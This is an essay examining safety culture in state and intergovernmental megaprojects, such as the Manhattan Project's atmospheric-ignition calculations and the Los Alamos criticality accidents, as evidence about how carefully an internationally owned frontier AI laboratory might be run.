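# Safety culture in state and intergovernmental megaprojects as evidence about an international AI project

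## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Private companies build most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some researchers propose that governments take over this work together through an internationally owned AI laboratory. Several governments would own and oversee this organisation, which would build frontier AI itself instead of only inspecting what others build. No such laboratory exists, and people who write about the idea disagree about whether it would be more or less careful than the companies. Governments have run other dangerous technical programmes, alone and jointly, since the 1940s. The records show a good deal about how carefully they ran them, which is relevant to this question.

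The argument that a single international project would be safer starts with competition. A company that stops to check a system may lose ground to a rival that doesn't, and its investors expect a return. A sole laboratory would have no rivals and no need to make a profit. *Taking control* (2023) contrasts a single multinational project with a race between corporations, and Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, expect such a project to make runaway AI systems much less likely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that having several decision-makers would probably make a shared project safer and harder to misuse.

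Sceptics think governments bring pressures of their own. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, tentatively favours an international project, but the drawbacks it lists include bureaucracy and, with it, the chance that plain incompetence lets an AI system take control. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any economically useful task a person can. An earlier Forethought note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), argues that competing companies have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research, which a single project would lose. If its founders had set it up to beat China, they might also find it politically harder to slow down when slowing down mattered most. Secrecy could add to these problems, because the closed-off facilities, isolated network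 and security clearances that *Taking control* recommends would make it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes as well as making theft harder.

The laboratory would probably be an intergovernmental organisation, a body that states create by treaty and that usually has legal immunities in the country where it sits. Forethought proposes that it contract out the development work to one or more existing AI companies, so the same engineers could end up training the same kind of system by the same methods. Misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, is a fault in the system, so changing the owner would not remove it. But the owner decides how much time and money go into looking for the fault, who hears about it, and whether anyone can halt the work when it is found. These are matters of organisation, and other dangerous industries call the part that concerns habits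 and priorities "safety culture".

### Safety culture

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. It used the term again in a set of safety principles in 1988, still without settling what it meant. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists call INSAG-4, defined it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance".

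Much of what INSAG asked for would suit any organisation that handles something dangerous. Senior management should issue a policy that puts safety above production and schedules when they conflict. It should also make responsibilities clear and provide enough people and money for staff to work without undue haste. Large organisations should have an internal safety unit that reports to senior management, and competent people from outside the normal chain of command should review the work. Managers should not reward output alone, or punish errors in a way that teaches staff to hide them. Governments should give regulators adequate staff, funds and powers, and protect them from interference. That protection would be harder to guarantee for an internationally owned AI laboratory, because the governments protecting the regulator would also own the laboratory.

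INSAG wanted three things from individuals: a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. Before starting a task, workers should ask what could go wrong and what the consequences would be. During the task, they should follow the procedure, avoid shortcuts, and stop to think if something unexpected happens. They should also record their results, including routine ones. INSAG stressed that following good procedures mechanically is not enough.

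Attitudes are hard to see, and INSAG expected every organisation to reply that it did all this already, so it listed signs that someone could check. It asked whether an independent examination comes before any special test or modification of the plant, whether staff report errors that had no apparent consequences, and whether a candidate's attitude to safety has ever decided a promotion. It also asked how often production displaces scheduled training, how many work orders are pending, and how long safety systems have been out of service. It asked research organisations where someone who finds a result that undermines an earlier safety analysis can appeal if the first person they tell does nothing. An AI laboratory might usefully ask the same question. INSAG meant these questions as prompts for self-examination and warned against treating them as a yes-or-no checklist.

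The IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002) described three stages through which organisations tend to pass. At first they comply with rules that others impose. Later they set their own safety targets. The agency thought few nuclear organisations had fully reached the third stage, in which nearly everyone takes an active part in improving safety.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial accidents, took the words "overriding priority" literally in a talk, *The use and abuse of culture* (2018). He argued that by this standard most organisations have no safety culture at all, because safety does not come first for most of them and perhaps cannot if they are to stay in business. The only exceptions he could suggest were bodies not strictly in business, such as parts of the military, and those only in peacetime. He made the point as an aside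 and offered no data for it. The exception is close to the hopeful case for a state-owned laboratory, but the peacetime condition is close to the sceptics' answer, since governments that believe they are in an AI race may not behave as if they were at peace. A definition that excludes almost every organisation is no use for comparing programmes, so safety culture here means the shared habits and priorities, in an organisation and its staff, that give safety the attention its importance warrants, and an organisation can have it to a greater or lesser degree.

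### The circularity problem

Safety culture becomes a circular explanation when investigators infer a poor culture from an accident and people then cite that culture as the accident's cause. *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (Strauch, 2015), written by an investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, quotes a journal editorial that called this habit "convenient". *Setting culture apart* (Myers, Nyce and Dekker, 2014) criticises safety researchers for stretching "culture" to cover beliefs, behaviour, hierarchy and job design all at once, which made it difficult to tell the supposed cause from its effects. INSAG-4 is itself open to the charge of circularity, because it counted a plant's long-run safety performance among the signs of a good culture.

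Even the first use of the term "safety culture" raises the problem. In 1986 INSAG applied it to operators who, it believed, had broken the rules. INSAG revised its account in 1992. *Safety Culture* (Reiman and Rollenhagen, 2017) recounts that by then a deficient culture looked like an even better explanation. It may have been, but a diagnosis that stays the same after the accepted facts change so much needs some independent support.

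Researchers can test whether safety culture predicts accidents by measuring the culture first and counting the accidents afterwards. Reiman and Rollenhagen found surprisingly few studies that had done this. In one, Morrow and colleagues surveyed 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear sites. Sites with lower scores tended to have more unplanned reactor shutdowns, though scores were more consistently related to safety performance in the same year than a year later. In another, Bergman and colleagues matched 7,467 survey responses from a chemical manufacturer to more than 14,000 incident records. The survey results predicted incidents, but they stopped being predictive soonest for the most severe ones.

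The best-known single case, from the Norwegian oil and gas platform Snorre Alpha, is even more worrying. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared a 2003 survey of the platform's workers with two investigations of a gas blowout there in 2004. The survey had missed the problems that the investigations found. According to Strauch, workers had believed that people on the platform followed procedures and reported incidents far more faithfully than the investigation later showed. This suggests that staff's sincere beliefs about their own carefulness are weak evidence about a rare and severe event, though one platform doesn't prove that surveys are worthless.

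Hopkins (2018) offers a more practical approach in a book chapter. *The Use and Abuse of “Culture”* recommends using culture as a description and then asking what produced it. His example is a 1999 rail crash near Sydney, to which a "culture of on-time running" had contributed by encouraging drivers to speed. Stopping at that description would have been useless. Senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day, late drivers faced sanctions, and large numbers of staff worked solely on keeping trains on schedule. Anyone could have documented these practices before the crash. Myers and his co-authors disagree with Hopkins about what culture is (they reserve the word for beliefs and meanings, he for collective practices), but both would have researchers examine the organisation's structure in its own right.

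### Six questions for every case

The questions about each programme follow from this. A historian can look for the answers in minutes, memoranda, budgets and organisation charts from before any accident, and can ask the same questions about a programme that never had one.

The first question is what pushed the programme to proceed, such as a deadline, a rival, a budget or a political promise. The second is who raised the danger, and from what position. A warning from the chief scientist differs from one from a contractor's engineer, even when the wording is identical.

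The next question is who reviewed the danger. The reviewer might be a colleague, an internal committee, or an independent regulator, meaning a safety authority that does not answer to the people responsible for the project's output.

Review matters little if no one can act on it, so the fourth question is who could stop the work. Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a project or block its next step on safety grounds. Organisations often invite people to speak up without giving them this power. Myers and colleagues describe hospitals that train junior staff to question surgeons, even though the juniors still need letters of recommendation from those surgeons. The oil company BP went further after its 2010 Gulf of Mexico blowout. According to Hopkins, it gave each business unit a safety manager who reported through a separate chain of command up to the chief executive, so the unit's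 head could no longer damage that manager's career for saying no.

The fifth question is what the programme kept secret, and from whom. Hiding a design from a foreign power is different from hiding a known fault from the operators, although the same classification can do both.

The last question is what people did about earlier warnings. Many accidents have a precursor event, an earlier incident that revealed the fault behind the later one. An organization has to act on warnings as well as notice them. A few months before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had been teaching staff there to notice and report signs of danger. They learned to do it well, but Hopkins found that the company had set aside no extra resources for responding to the reports, and people soon lost faith in the exercise.

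### Planetary and ordinary hazards

Some of these programmes faced two kinds of danger. Ordinary industrial hazards, such as falls, fires, radiation doses and burst pipes, hurt particular people or places, while a planetary hazard could harm the whole world. Physicists on the wartime bomb project had to ask whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had to ask whether a collider might destroy the Earth.

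Care about one kind of safety does not guarantee care about another. Reiman and Rollenhagen doubt that the same measures of culture suit every type of safety. They were comparing the prevention of workplace injuries with the prevention of explosions. Extending their doubt to planetary risk is an inference, but the gap there is surely wider. Hopkins remembers walking downstairs at a large company with a bag in each hand when a manager offered to take one so that he could hold the handrail. He thought big companies enforce such rules rigidly when they should be attending to more serious things. A team could equally study the end of the world conscientiously and be careless about its own equipment.

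The two kinds also differ in how people can learn about them. INSAG told managers to treat errors as experience others could learn from, which is good advice when errors are small and frequent. A planetary accident would leave no chance to try again, so the main protection is a catastrophe assessment, a study done before an experiment to determine whether it could cause harm on a planetary scale. The quality of the assessment depends on its argument and on who was free to criticize it. Misalignment may belong to both kinds, because people can learn from minor cases by trial and error but not from the worst imaginable case.

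### How the cases were chosen

The cases are the American atomic bomb project and the weapons programme that followed it, the Soviet reactor programme, CERN, the ITER fusion project in France, the US Navy's reactors and the Space Shuttle. In each case, one or more governments were in charge, the technology was hazardous or people feared that it was, and enough of the record is public to address the six questions. Only CERN and ITER are intergovernmental organisations. The others belonged to a single state, so they are better evidence about political pressure and secrecy than about shared control. The set includes no competing private companies, so the cases alone cannot show whether governments are more or less careful than firms.

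Famous failures are over-represented among these cases, because disasters lead to official inquiries and many books, while programmes that work without incident do not. The cases are therefore not a sound basis for estimating an accident rate, but they can show how precautions broke down in some programmes and held in others.

The Onagawa nuclear plant in Japan shows what this kind of selection leaves out, though it is not one of the cases because it belongs to a power company. It was the nuclear plant closest to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake that led to the Fukushima disaster, and all three of its reactors shut down safely. Reiman and Rollenhagen credit its strong safety culture, which could be the same circular argument applied to a good outcome. But they can also point to evidence from before the earthquake. Before construction began, the company searched the literature and interviewed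 local people about past tsunamis, and found that their average height was about 3 metres. It built the plant 14.8 metres above the sea, high enough to clear the 14.3-metre wave that arrived in 2011.

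## The Manhattan Project's calculations on igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British help. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium and plutonium. In 1942, three years before the first bomb test, the physicist Edward Teller realised that the explosion would produce heat without precedent on Earth. He wondered whether it might start fusion in the surrounding air, a reaction in which light nuclei join and release energy. If the reaction heated the neighbouring air enough, it would spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone.

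Physicists on the project calculated that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, and later work has confirmed their conclusion. But they did the calculation in secret, during a war, while trying to build the bomb. How careful they were depends partly on how much they had worked out before the first bomb test, which popular accounts often get wrong.

### From Berkeley to Trinity

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Hans Bethe, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber. Among other things, they discussed a proposal for a much larger weapon, the future hydrogen bomb, in which a fission bomb would set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. This raised the worry that a bomb that could ignite deuterium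 might conceivably ignite the air too.

Bethe later recalled Teller pointing out that two nitrogen nuclei could collide, turn into oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Bethe checked the numbers. He said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", as Philip Ball reports in Nautilus, and that he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. John Lestone, a scientist quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, says Bethe went away and came back an hour later to say "rubbish", though this version may have been embellished.

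Ball puts Oppenheimer's visit to Compton in July 1943, when Los Alamos was already open. Bethe remembered the visit as taking place in 1942. Ord (2022) also gives 1942 in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a philosopher's study of what the project can teach developers of other powerful technologies. The earlier date fits better with the Berkeley meeting.

Once Los Alamos was running, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski. In a 1991 interview, published by Scientific American as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Konopinski and a colleague then wrote "one or two very good papers" that settled the question. The project's first bomb test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

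People usually cite *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, better known as LA-602. The report appears to date from 1946, too late to have cleared the Trinity test, though some popular accounts date it six months before the test. It bears a document-room stamp with a 1946 date. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), a letter by the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, dates it to 14 August 1946, and Physics Today also places it in the year after the test. A seminar notice from IF PAN, a Polish physics institute, gives April 1946, which is still nine months after Trinity, but August has better support.

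Much less documentation from before the test is public. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the subject, LA-001, in 1943, but they never published it and historians know it only from references. Oppenheimer summarised the Berkeley meeting in an August 1942 memorandum, which *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* cites for its discussion of fusion fuels.

*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official history of Los Alamos, gives the fullest description of the wartime work. David Hawkins, who wrote the volume on the war years in 1946 and 1947, recorded that the question of ignition received "the most careful attention" early in the project, and he gave some of the results. LA-602 was written at about the same time, so he may have mixed its findings with the earlier ones. The project almost certainly did a serious calculation before July 1945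 and probably wrote it down, but outsiders cannot now check how closely it resembled the 1946 version.

### The physics of LA-602

Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which in a gas requires an extremely high temperature. Physicists express such temperatures as energies in electron volts. One million electron volts (1 MeV) corresponds to more than 11 billion degrees.

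Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concentrated on nitrogen, because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen, carbon or the rare gases. The reaction that worried them most turns two nitrogen nuclei into one of magnesium and one of helium, and releases 17.7 MeV. They compared the rate at which this reaction would add energy to hot air with the rate at which the air would lose energy as radiation. They called the loss divided by the gain the "safety factor". As long as it stays above 1, the air loses energy faster than the reaction adds it, and the reaction dies out.

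The gain for each nitrogen nucleus is

energy per second = ½ × n × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹) and Q is the 17.7 MeV from each reaction. The term ⟨σv⟩ is an average, over all collisions, of the relative speed v multiplied by the cross-section σ. The cross-section is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, and physicists measure it in barns, a barn being 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres.

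Nobody had measured the cross-section for fusion between two nitrogen nuclei. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" used 2 barns, roughly the physical size of the nuclei, as though every collision led to fusion. With that value, each nucleus at high temperatures would gain 0.42√T MeV per microsecond, where T is the temperature in MeV. At 10 MeV, the gain would be about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

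Air this hot is a mixture of bare nuclei and free electrons. The nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons, which radiate it when they swerve past a nucleus. This radiation escapes instead of keeping the gas hot, because air is so transparent to it. The paper calculates the rate of energy loss by finding the electron temperature at which electrons radiate energy exactly as fast as they receive it from the nuclei.

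Where the physicists were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. Besides the large cross-section, they assumed that every fusion would follow the high-energy route to magnesium, although other outcomes were possible. In their first estimate, they also assumed that the products would deposit all their energy where the fusion occurred, although some would escape. They made two calculations for slower collisions. In one, the cross-section dropped steeply below about 8.6 MeV, the energy two nitrogen nuclei need to overcome their repulsion. In the more pessimistic one, it stayed at 2 barns at all speeds.

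The safety factor depends heavily on temperature. In cooler air, few nuclei can overcome their repulsion, and energy losses are thousands of times larger than gains. This ratio falls as the air gets hotter. Hawkins and colleagues give a factor of 60 at 3 MeV, a temperature about 100 times the one at which deuterium was expected to start burning and even further above that of a fission bomb. LA-602 gives a minimum factor of about 1.6, just above 10 MeV, and calls the decline disquieting.

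A margin of 1.6 is small when the world is at stake. The gain is proportional to the cross-section, so a true value above about 3.2 barns would have eliminated the margin at that temperature. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no reason to expect a value larger than the cross-sectional area of the nuclei, but they had no measurement to rule it out.

The second argument was that no bomb could heat enough air to ignite the atmosphere. The helium nuclei from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air before they stop. In a smaller fireball most of them would escape and take their energy with them, so the hot region would need a radius of at least 57 metres. Heating a sphere of that size to 10 MeV would take all the energy from about 1.5 million kilograms of fissile material. At most 1 per cent of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air, which raises the requirement to about 150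 million kilograms. Hawkins and colleagues report that Serber's early estimate of the plutonium needed for a bomb was 5 kilograms.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" says that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because burning deuterium puts less of its energy into radiation. But in a large fireball, the radiation would collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off more of their energy. This form of the Compton effect would begin to suppress the reaction after about 100 metres.

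The ending of LA-602 is less confident than its opening summary. It leaves a distant possibility that some "less simple mode of burning" could keep itself going. Even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause an earth shock and radioactive contamination that would be catastrophic worldwide. The safety factor does not measure this danger. LA-602 concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks satisfactory experimental foundations.

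Some of that work came much later. The physicist Gregory Breit studied the problem again in 1952, and Batzel cites a measurement of the nitrogen cross-sections that appeared only in 1974, twenty-eight years after LA-602, and showed the steep drop at lower energies that theory had predicted. Batzel's staff also ran a new computer calculation. Even assuming a cross-section five times the geometric size of the nuclei and a 375-megaton explosion, they found that the reaction died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the bomb. Batzel ran a weapons laboratory and was answering a critic of nuclear weapons, so he was hardly neutral, but in 1979 two Livermore physicists published a full analysis in a journal, where anyone could check it. The conclusion that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere was right, but this later work doesn't establish how sure anyone could have been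 of it in July 1945.

### The three-in-a-million threshold

The most famous number for this risk comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. According to the passage reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth were more than about three in a million. Buck wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower. If she was right, the project had a numerical limit for planetary risk and only just met it. Some AI researchers have since named the "Compton constant" after him, using it to mean an estimate of the chance of losing control of a very powerful AI system.

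There are good reasons to doubt the story. Buck gave the threshold in her own words, without quoting Compton. Ball points out that many of the quotations she did use repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview really took place. The surviving physics doesn't support her either, because LA-602 and the official history both compare two rates of energy flow and contain no probability that could have come out just under three in a million.

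Bethe believed that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The dispute became public in 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated her figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and warned that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the air or the oceans. Bethe replied in the same journal: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Bethe was right that a safety factor does not translate into odds. If the physics in the calculation is correct, a factor of 1.6 means that the reaction fails every time. But anyone deciding whether to fire the bomb also has to consider that the calculation might be wrong, and that is a question of probability even if nobody can put a good number on it. Ord thinks the chance of a major error should have been below 1 per cent, and he doubts that it was, because scientists from the same laboratory later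 underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb test by a factor of three. The comparison is fair but limited. An error in the ignition calculation would have been fatal only if it was large and made ignition look less likely than it was, and LA-602 used assumptions that made ignition look more likely. Someone in 1945 should probably have judged the chance of disaster to be very small, but there is no basis for putting it at three in a million.

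Other evidence suggests that not everyone shared Bethe's certainty. According to Physics Today, Compton recalled in his memoir that he and Oppenheimer had concluded that further experiments were needed to confirm that the reaction could not run away. There were still no data on the relevant cross-sections when the bomb went off, so the magazine does not call ignition impossible by the standards of the time. Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was promoting the hydrogen bomb and so had a motive to overstate the earlier uncertainty. Still, he had raised the problem himself, and he did not describe the risk at Trinity as zero.

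The mood at the test site is harder to judge. The evening before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Bethe told Scientific American that Fermi did not believe in the danger and wanted to relieve the tension, though Bethe thought a few people might have taken the bet. Bethe himself worried only that the bomb would fizzle, because he had helped design the device that started its chain reaction. James Conant, one of the project's overseers, had expected a brief flash. When white light seemed to fill the sky for seconds, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire. Conant was a chemist with access to the project's best advice, so his reaction suggests that the theorists' assurances had not fully convinced all of the project's leaders.

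### Who checked, and who could have stopped the test

Much of this looks like exemplary care. A senior scientist raised the danger three years before the test, and the warning soon reached both Oppenheimer and his superior. Bethe was free to tell Teller that he was wrong. Teller then handed the problem to a capable colleague and eventually put his name to the refutation. The physicists also kept returning to the question after Trinity, when they could easily have treated one successful test as proof. Ord credits them with putting some of their best people on the problem and suspects that other teams would have dismissed it.

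Compton's stated priorities were also right. He recalled thinking that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. That is a striking view for a leader of a wartime weapons project, although he wrote it down afterwards and never had to act on it.

The case against the project is that everyone who checked the danger was also working on the bomb. INSAG later advised that people outside the chain of command should review dangerous work, but Los Alamos had no equivalent practice. Ord observes that an ordinary academic paper gets more outside review than this calculation did, and that scientists who wanted the bomb for their country were vulnerable to motivated thinking. He suggests two remedies that would have worked even under wartime secrecy. The project could have asked a "red team" to build the strongest case for not proceeding, and it could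 have had a second group of physicists work on the same problem independently to see whether their answers matched. Bethe's early check partly substituted for that second group, but he had already heard Teller's argument and later led the theoretical division that helped design the bomb.

During the war, outsiders did not know about the risk and so could not object to it. There is no evidence that the scientists took the question to civilian leaders in Washington, and the government kept LA-602 secret until 1973. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics, wrote to Bethe that he feared a planned underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he found any argument for running "even the slightest risk" of such a disaster weak. He also expected a public backlash against science if people later discovered that the assurances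 rested on flimsy evidence. Los Alamos forwarded his views to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, but there is no record that they changed anything. That same month, Bethe published an article on whether air or water could explode, which gave the public an answer decades before the calculation was released.

The power to stop the test stayed inside the project too. Compton evidently believed that he could have halted the work in 1942, and Groves and Oppenheimer could have postponed the firing. On the morning of the test, four people in the chain of command had switches that would abort the automatic sequence. One of them, the 25-year-old chemist Donald Hornig, watched a dial with his hand on a switch until the last second. The switches were there to protect against a technical fault, and by then nobody had the job of asking whether the test should take place at all.

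Taking the question to a head of state would not necessarily have helped. In Germany it did reach Hitler. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without limit, and got no final answer. By Speer's account, Hitler disliked the prospect of turning the Earth into a "glowing star" but also joked about it. Nautilus attributes the failure of the German bomb programme to doubts about whether it could deliver in time, not to this fear.

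The race with Germany put the project under pressure to avoid delay. Hawkins and colleagues wrote that once the laboratory had enough explosive material, every month's delay "had to be counted as a loss to the war". This pressure did not prevent the calculation, which needed only a few theorists and began long before there was a bomb to delay. Measuring the nitrogen cross-section would have been a better test of the project's priorities, because it would have taken equipment and experimental physicists away from the bomb. The project did not make the measurement, but it is unclear whether the race was the reason. The German threat had all but vanished by April 1945 (The Nation, 2025), and Germany surrendered in May. The project still carried out the Trinity test in July, during the war with Japan, so the pressure of a race can evidently continue after the rival is gone.

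The record therefore supports both readings, since the physicists were conscientious but accountable to no one outside the project. Their answer also rested partly on the electrical forces between nuclei, which Hawkins described as among the best understood phenomena in physics. Nobody has an equally solid theory of when AI misalignment will occur, so an internationally owned AI laboratory that reviewed itself in secret would depend on the same kind of integrity from its scientists, but with weaker science to guide them.

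Shared ownership might have helped most if the calculation had shown that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. As Ord notes, a German bomb would have carried the same danger as an American one. Stopping work at Los Alamos would not have protected anybody unless the Americans had also warned the Germans, which would have meant revealing the project to their enemy.

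## Radiation accidents, fallout and a misjudged bomb test in the American weapons programme

The American weapons programme studied atmospheric ignition conscientiously, but it also faced smaller and much better understood dangers. Its physicists assembled plutonium by hand, and its planners exploded the first bomb where fallout could reach ranches and small towns. In 1954 their successors tested a hydrogen bomb near inhabited islands. In each case someone inside the programme had seen the danger, or an earlier version of it, but the precautions were still inadequate.

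### Two deaths from one plutonium core

A lump of plutonium or enriched uranium is critical when its chain reaction can sustain itself. Adding material brings it closer to that point, as does surrounding it with something that reflects escaping neutrons back into it. To learn how much material a bomb needed, physicists at Los Alamos brought assemblies of these materials gradually closer to the critical point and counted the neutrons. Going slightly too far could release enough radiation in a fraction of a second to kill anyone standing beside the assembly, though it would not have caused a bomb-sized explosion.

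The laboratory had two early warnings. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in February 1945 that released more energy than its designers expected and left the uranium compound blistered and swollen. In June, water leaked into a box of uranium while staff were filling the tank around it. The experiment had no automatic shutdown, and people nearby received non-lethal doses of radiation. The laboratory used the same uranium again three days later. Nobody at the time counted either event as a criticality accident.

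On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist, was finishing an experiment with only a security guard in the building. He was stacking bricks of tungsten carbide, which reflects neutrons, around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere. His counters showed that the next brick would take the assembly past the critical point. As he pulled the brick away, he dropped it onto the assembly. He pushed it off at once, but he had already received a radiation dose of about 510 rem, and he died within a month. Without treatment, a dose of 400 to 500 rem kills roughly half of the people who receive it.

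Los Alamos had cast this core for a third bomb against Japan. Wellerstein (2013), in *The Third Core's Revenge*, writes that by 15 August it was clear the core would not be needed in the war. The experiment therefore had no obvious military deadline when Daghlian did it.

Nine months later Louis Slotin was working with the same core. He was about to leave for Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, where the United States was preparing its first post-war bomb tests. A colleague, Alvin Graves, planned experiments while Slotin was away and asked for a demonstration. Slotin offered to do one "in about two minutes". He lowered a hollow half-shell of beryllium, another neutron reflector, over the core, with one edge touching the shell below and a screwdriver holding up the other. The screwdriver slipped and the shell dropped. There was a blue flash, and Slotin threw the shell off, which stopped the reaction,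 but he had received more than 1,000 rem and died nine days later. The seven other people present received between about 37 and 360 rem.

Slotin had good reason to know the danger. He had helped write the report on Daghlian's accident and had since become head of the group that did these experiments. According to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014), Enrico Fermi told him he would be "dead within a year" if he kept ignoring the safety protocols.

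The laboratory had learned too little from the first death. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) identifies one new procedure that followed it, a ban on doing hazardous experiments alone. A companion would not have stopped Daghlian's brick from slipping, and several people were with Slotin when he had his accident. The danger came from holding a reflector over plutonium by hand, which the laboratory continued to allow. The people best qualified to object to the experiment were also the ones doing it, because Slotin's group was responsible for working out how everyone else at Los Alamos could handle such material safely.

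A week after the accident, Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who had been working across the room, wrote a report that Malenfant reprints. Schreiber thought Slotin was not negligent, partly because the observers "by their silence, agreed to the procedure". He also wrote that Slotin had inserted wedges to catch the shell and that the wedges had failed. But Wellerstein (2016), in *The blue flash*, says Slotin had just removed the spacer. The Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* relates the security guard's account, in which Slotin also used the screwdriver to take the spacers out. If these accounts are right, Slotin was more reckless than Schreiber believed. Schreiber's point about the observers holds either way, because nearly everyone in the room knew enough to protest and nobody did.

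Malenfant calls management negligent for failing to see the need for effective controls and procedures after the earlier accidents. He was writing fifty years later, in the format of a modern incident report, but Schreiber had noticed some of the same faults at the time. Schreiber defended Slotin but wrote that the demonstration had gone too fast, with too little thought about the method, and that there should have been a practice run without the plutonium.

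Secrecy had little to do with either death, although the guard at Slotin's demonstration later said he had not known what the sphere was. Wellerstein found that Los Alamos was remarkably open about the accident and that national newspapers reported it within four days. The schedule mattered more. Slotin was fitting the demonstration in before a trip, using a core that was due to be shipped to Bikini, and afterwards the laboratory postponed the shipment by only a week.

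Los Alamos then stopped all assembly by hand. It built a remote-control facility in a nearby canyon, with the control room a quarter of a mile from the experiments, and began using it in April 1947. Hutchinson and colleagues list the new requirements, including written procedures, two independent devices for shutting down the reaction, and a prediction of the critical point before anyone approached it. Schreiber had doubted that rules alone would help, because Slotin had nominally complied with the existing ones. He wanted several people to review each plan in advance, each with a veto, and observers whose job was to stop anything they thought hazardous, which would have been stop authority in the full sense. He also suggested moving people to other work as soon as they stopped feeling nervous about it.

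Distance turned out to be the best protection, because staff still made mistakes but were no longer in the room during the experiments. In 1951 an assembly at Los Alamos released about ten times as much energy as Daghlian's, and nobody received a dose. In 1952 two people independently made an error in calculating how much uranium they could safely bring together, and the team broke the rules by not plotting the data that would have revealed it. The uranium went past the critical point, again without hurting anyone.

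### Fallout from the Trinity test

An explosion near the ground sucks up soil, mixes it with radioactive debris and drops it downwind as fallout. Several weeks before Trinity, two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave. They estimated that someone in the area might receive about 22 roentgens within hours, when the official limit was 0.1 a day. A roentgen is a measure of exposure to gamma rays and is roughly equivalent to a rem. Hirschfelder later recalled that very few people believed him and Magee.

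The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified government records, concludes that safety was not a top priority for General Groves. He wanted to avoid lawsuits and, even more, publicity. When James Nolan, an Army doctor at Los Alamos, brought him a plan in June for monitoring radiation and evacuating towns, Groves asked whether Nolan was a propagandist for the Hearst newspaper chain. Stafford Warren, the project's senior medical officer, had to intervene before Groves approved the plan. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves did tell the governor of New Mexico that an evacuation might be necessary.

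Nolan had also asked for particular weather. In the last week of June the medical staff realised they could not count on it, because their superiors wanted to fire the bomb as soon as possible. President Truman was due to meet Stalin at Potsdam in mid-July. The staff therefore made their monitoring flexible enough to work with whatever wind they got.

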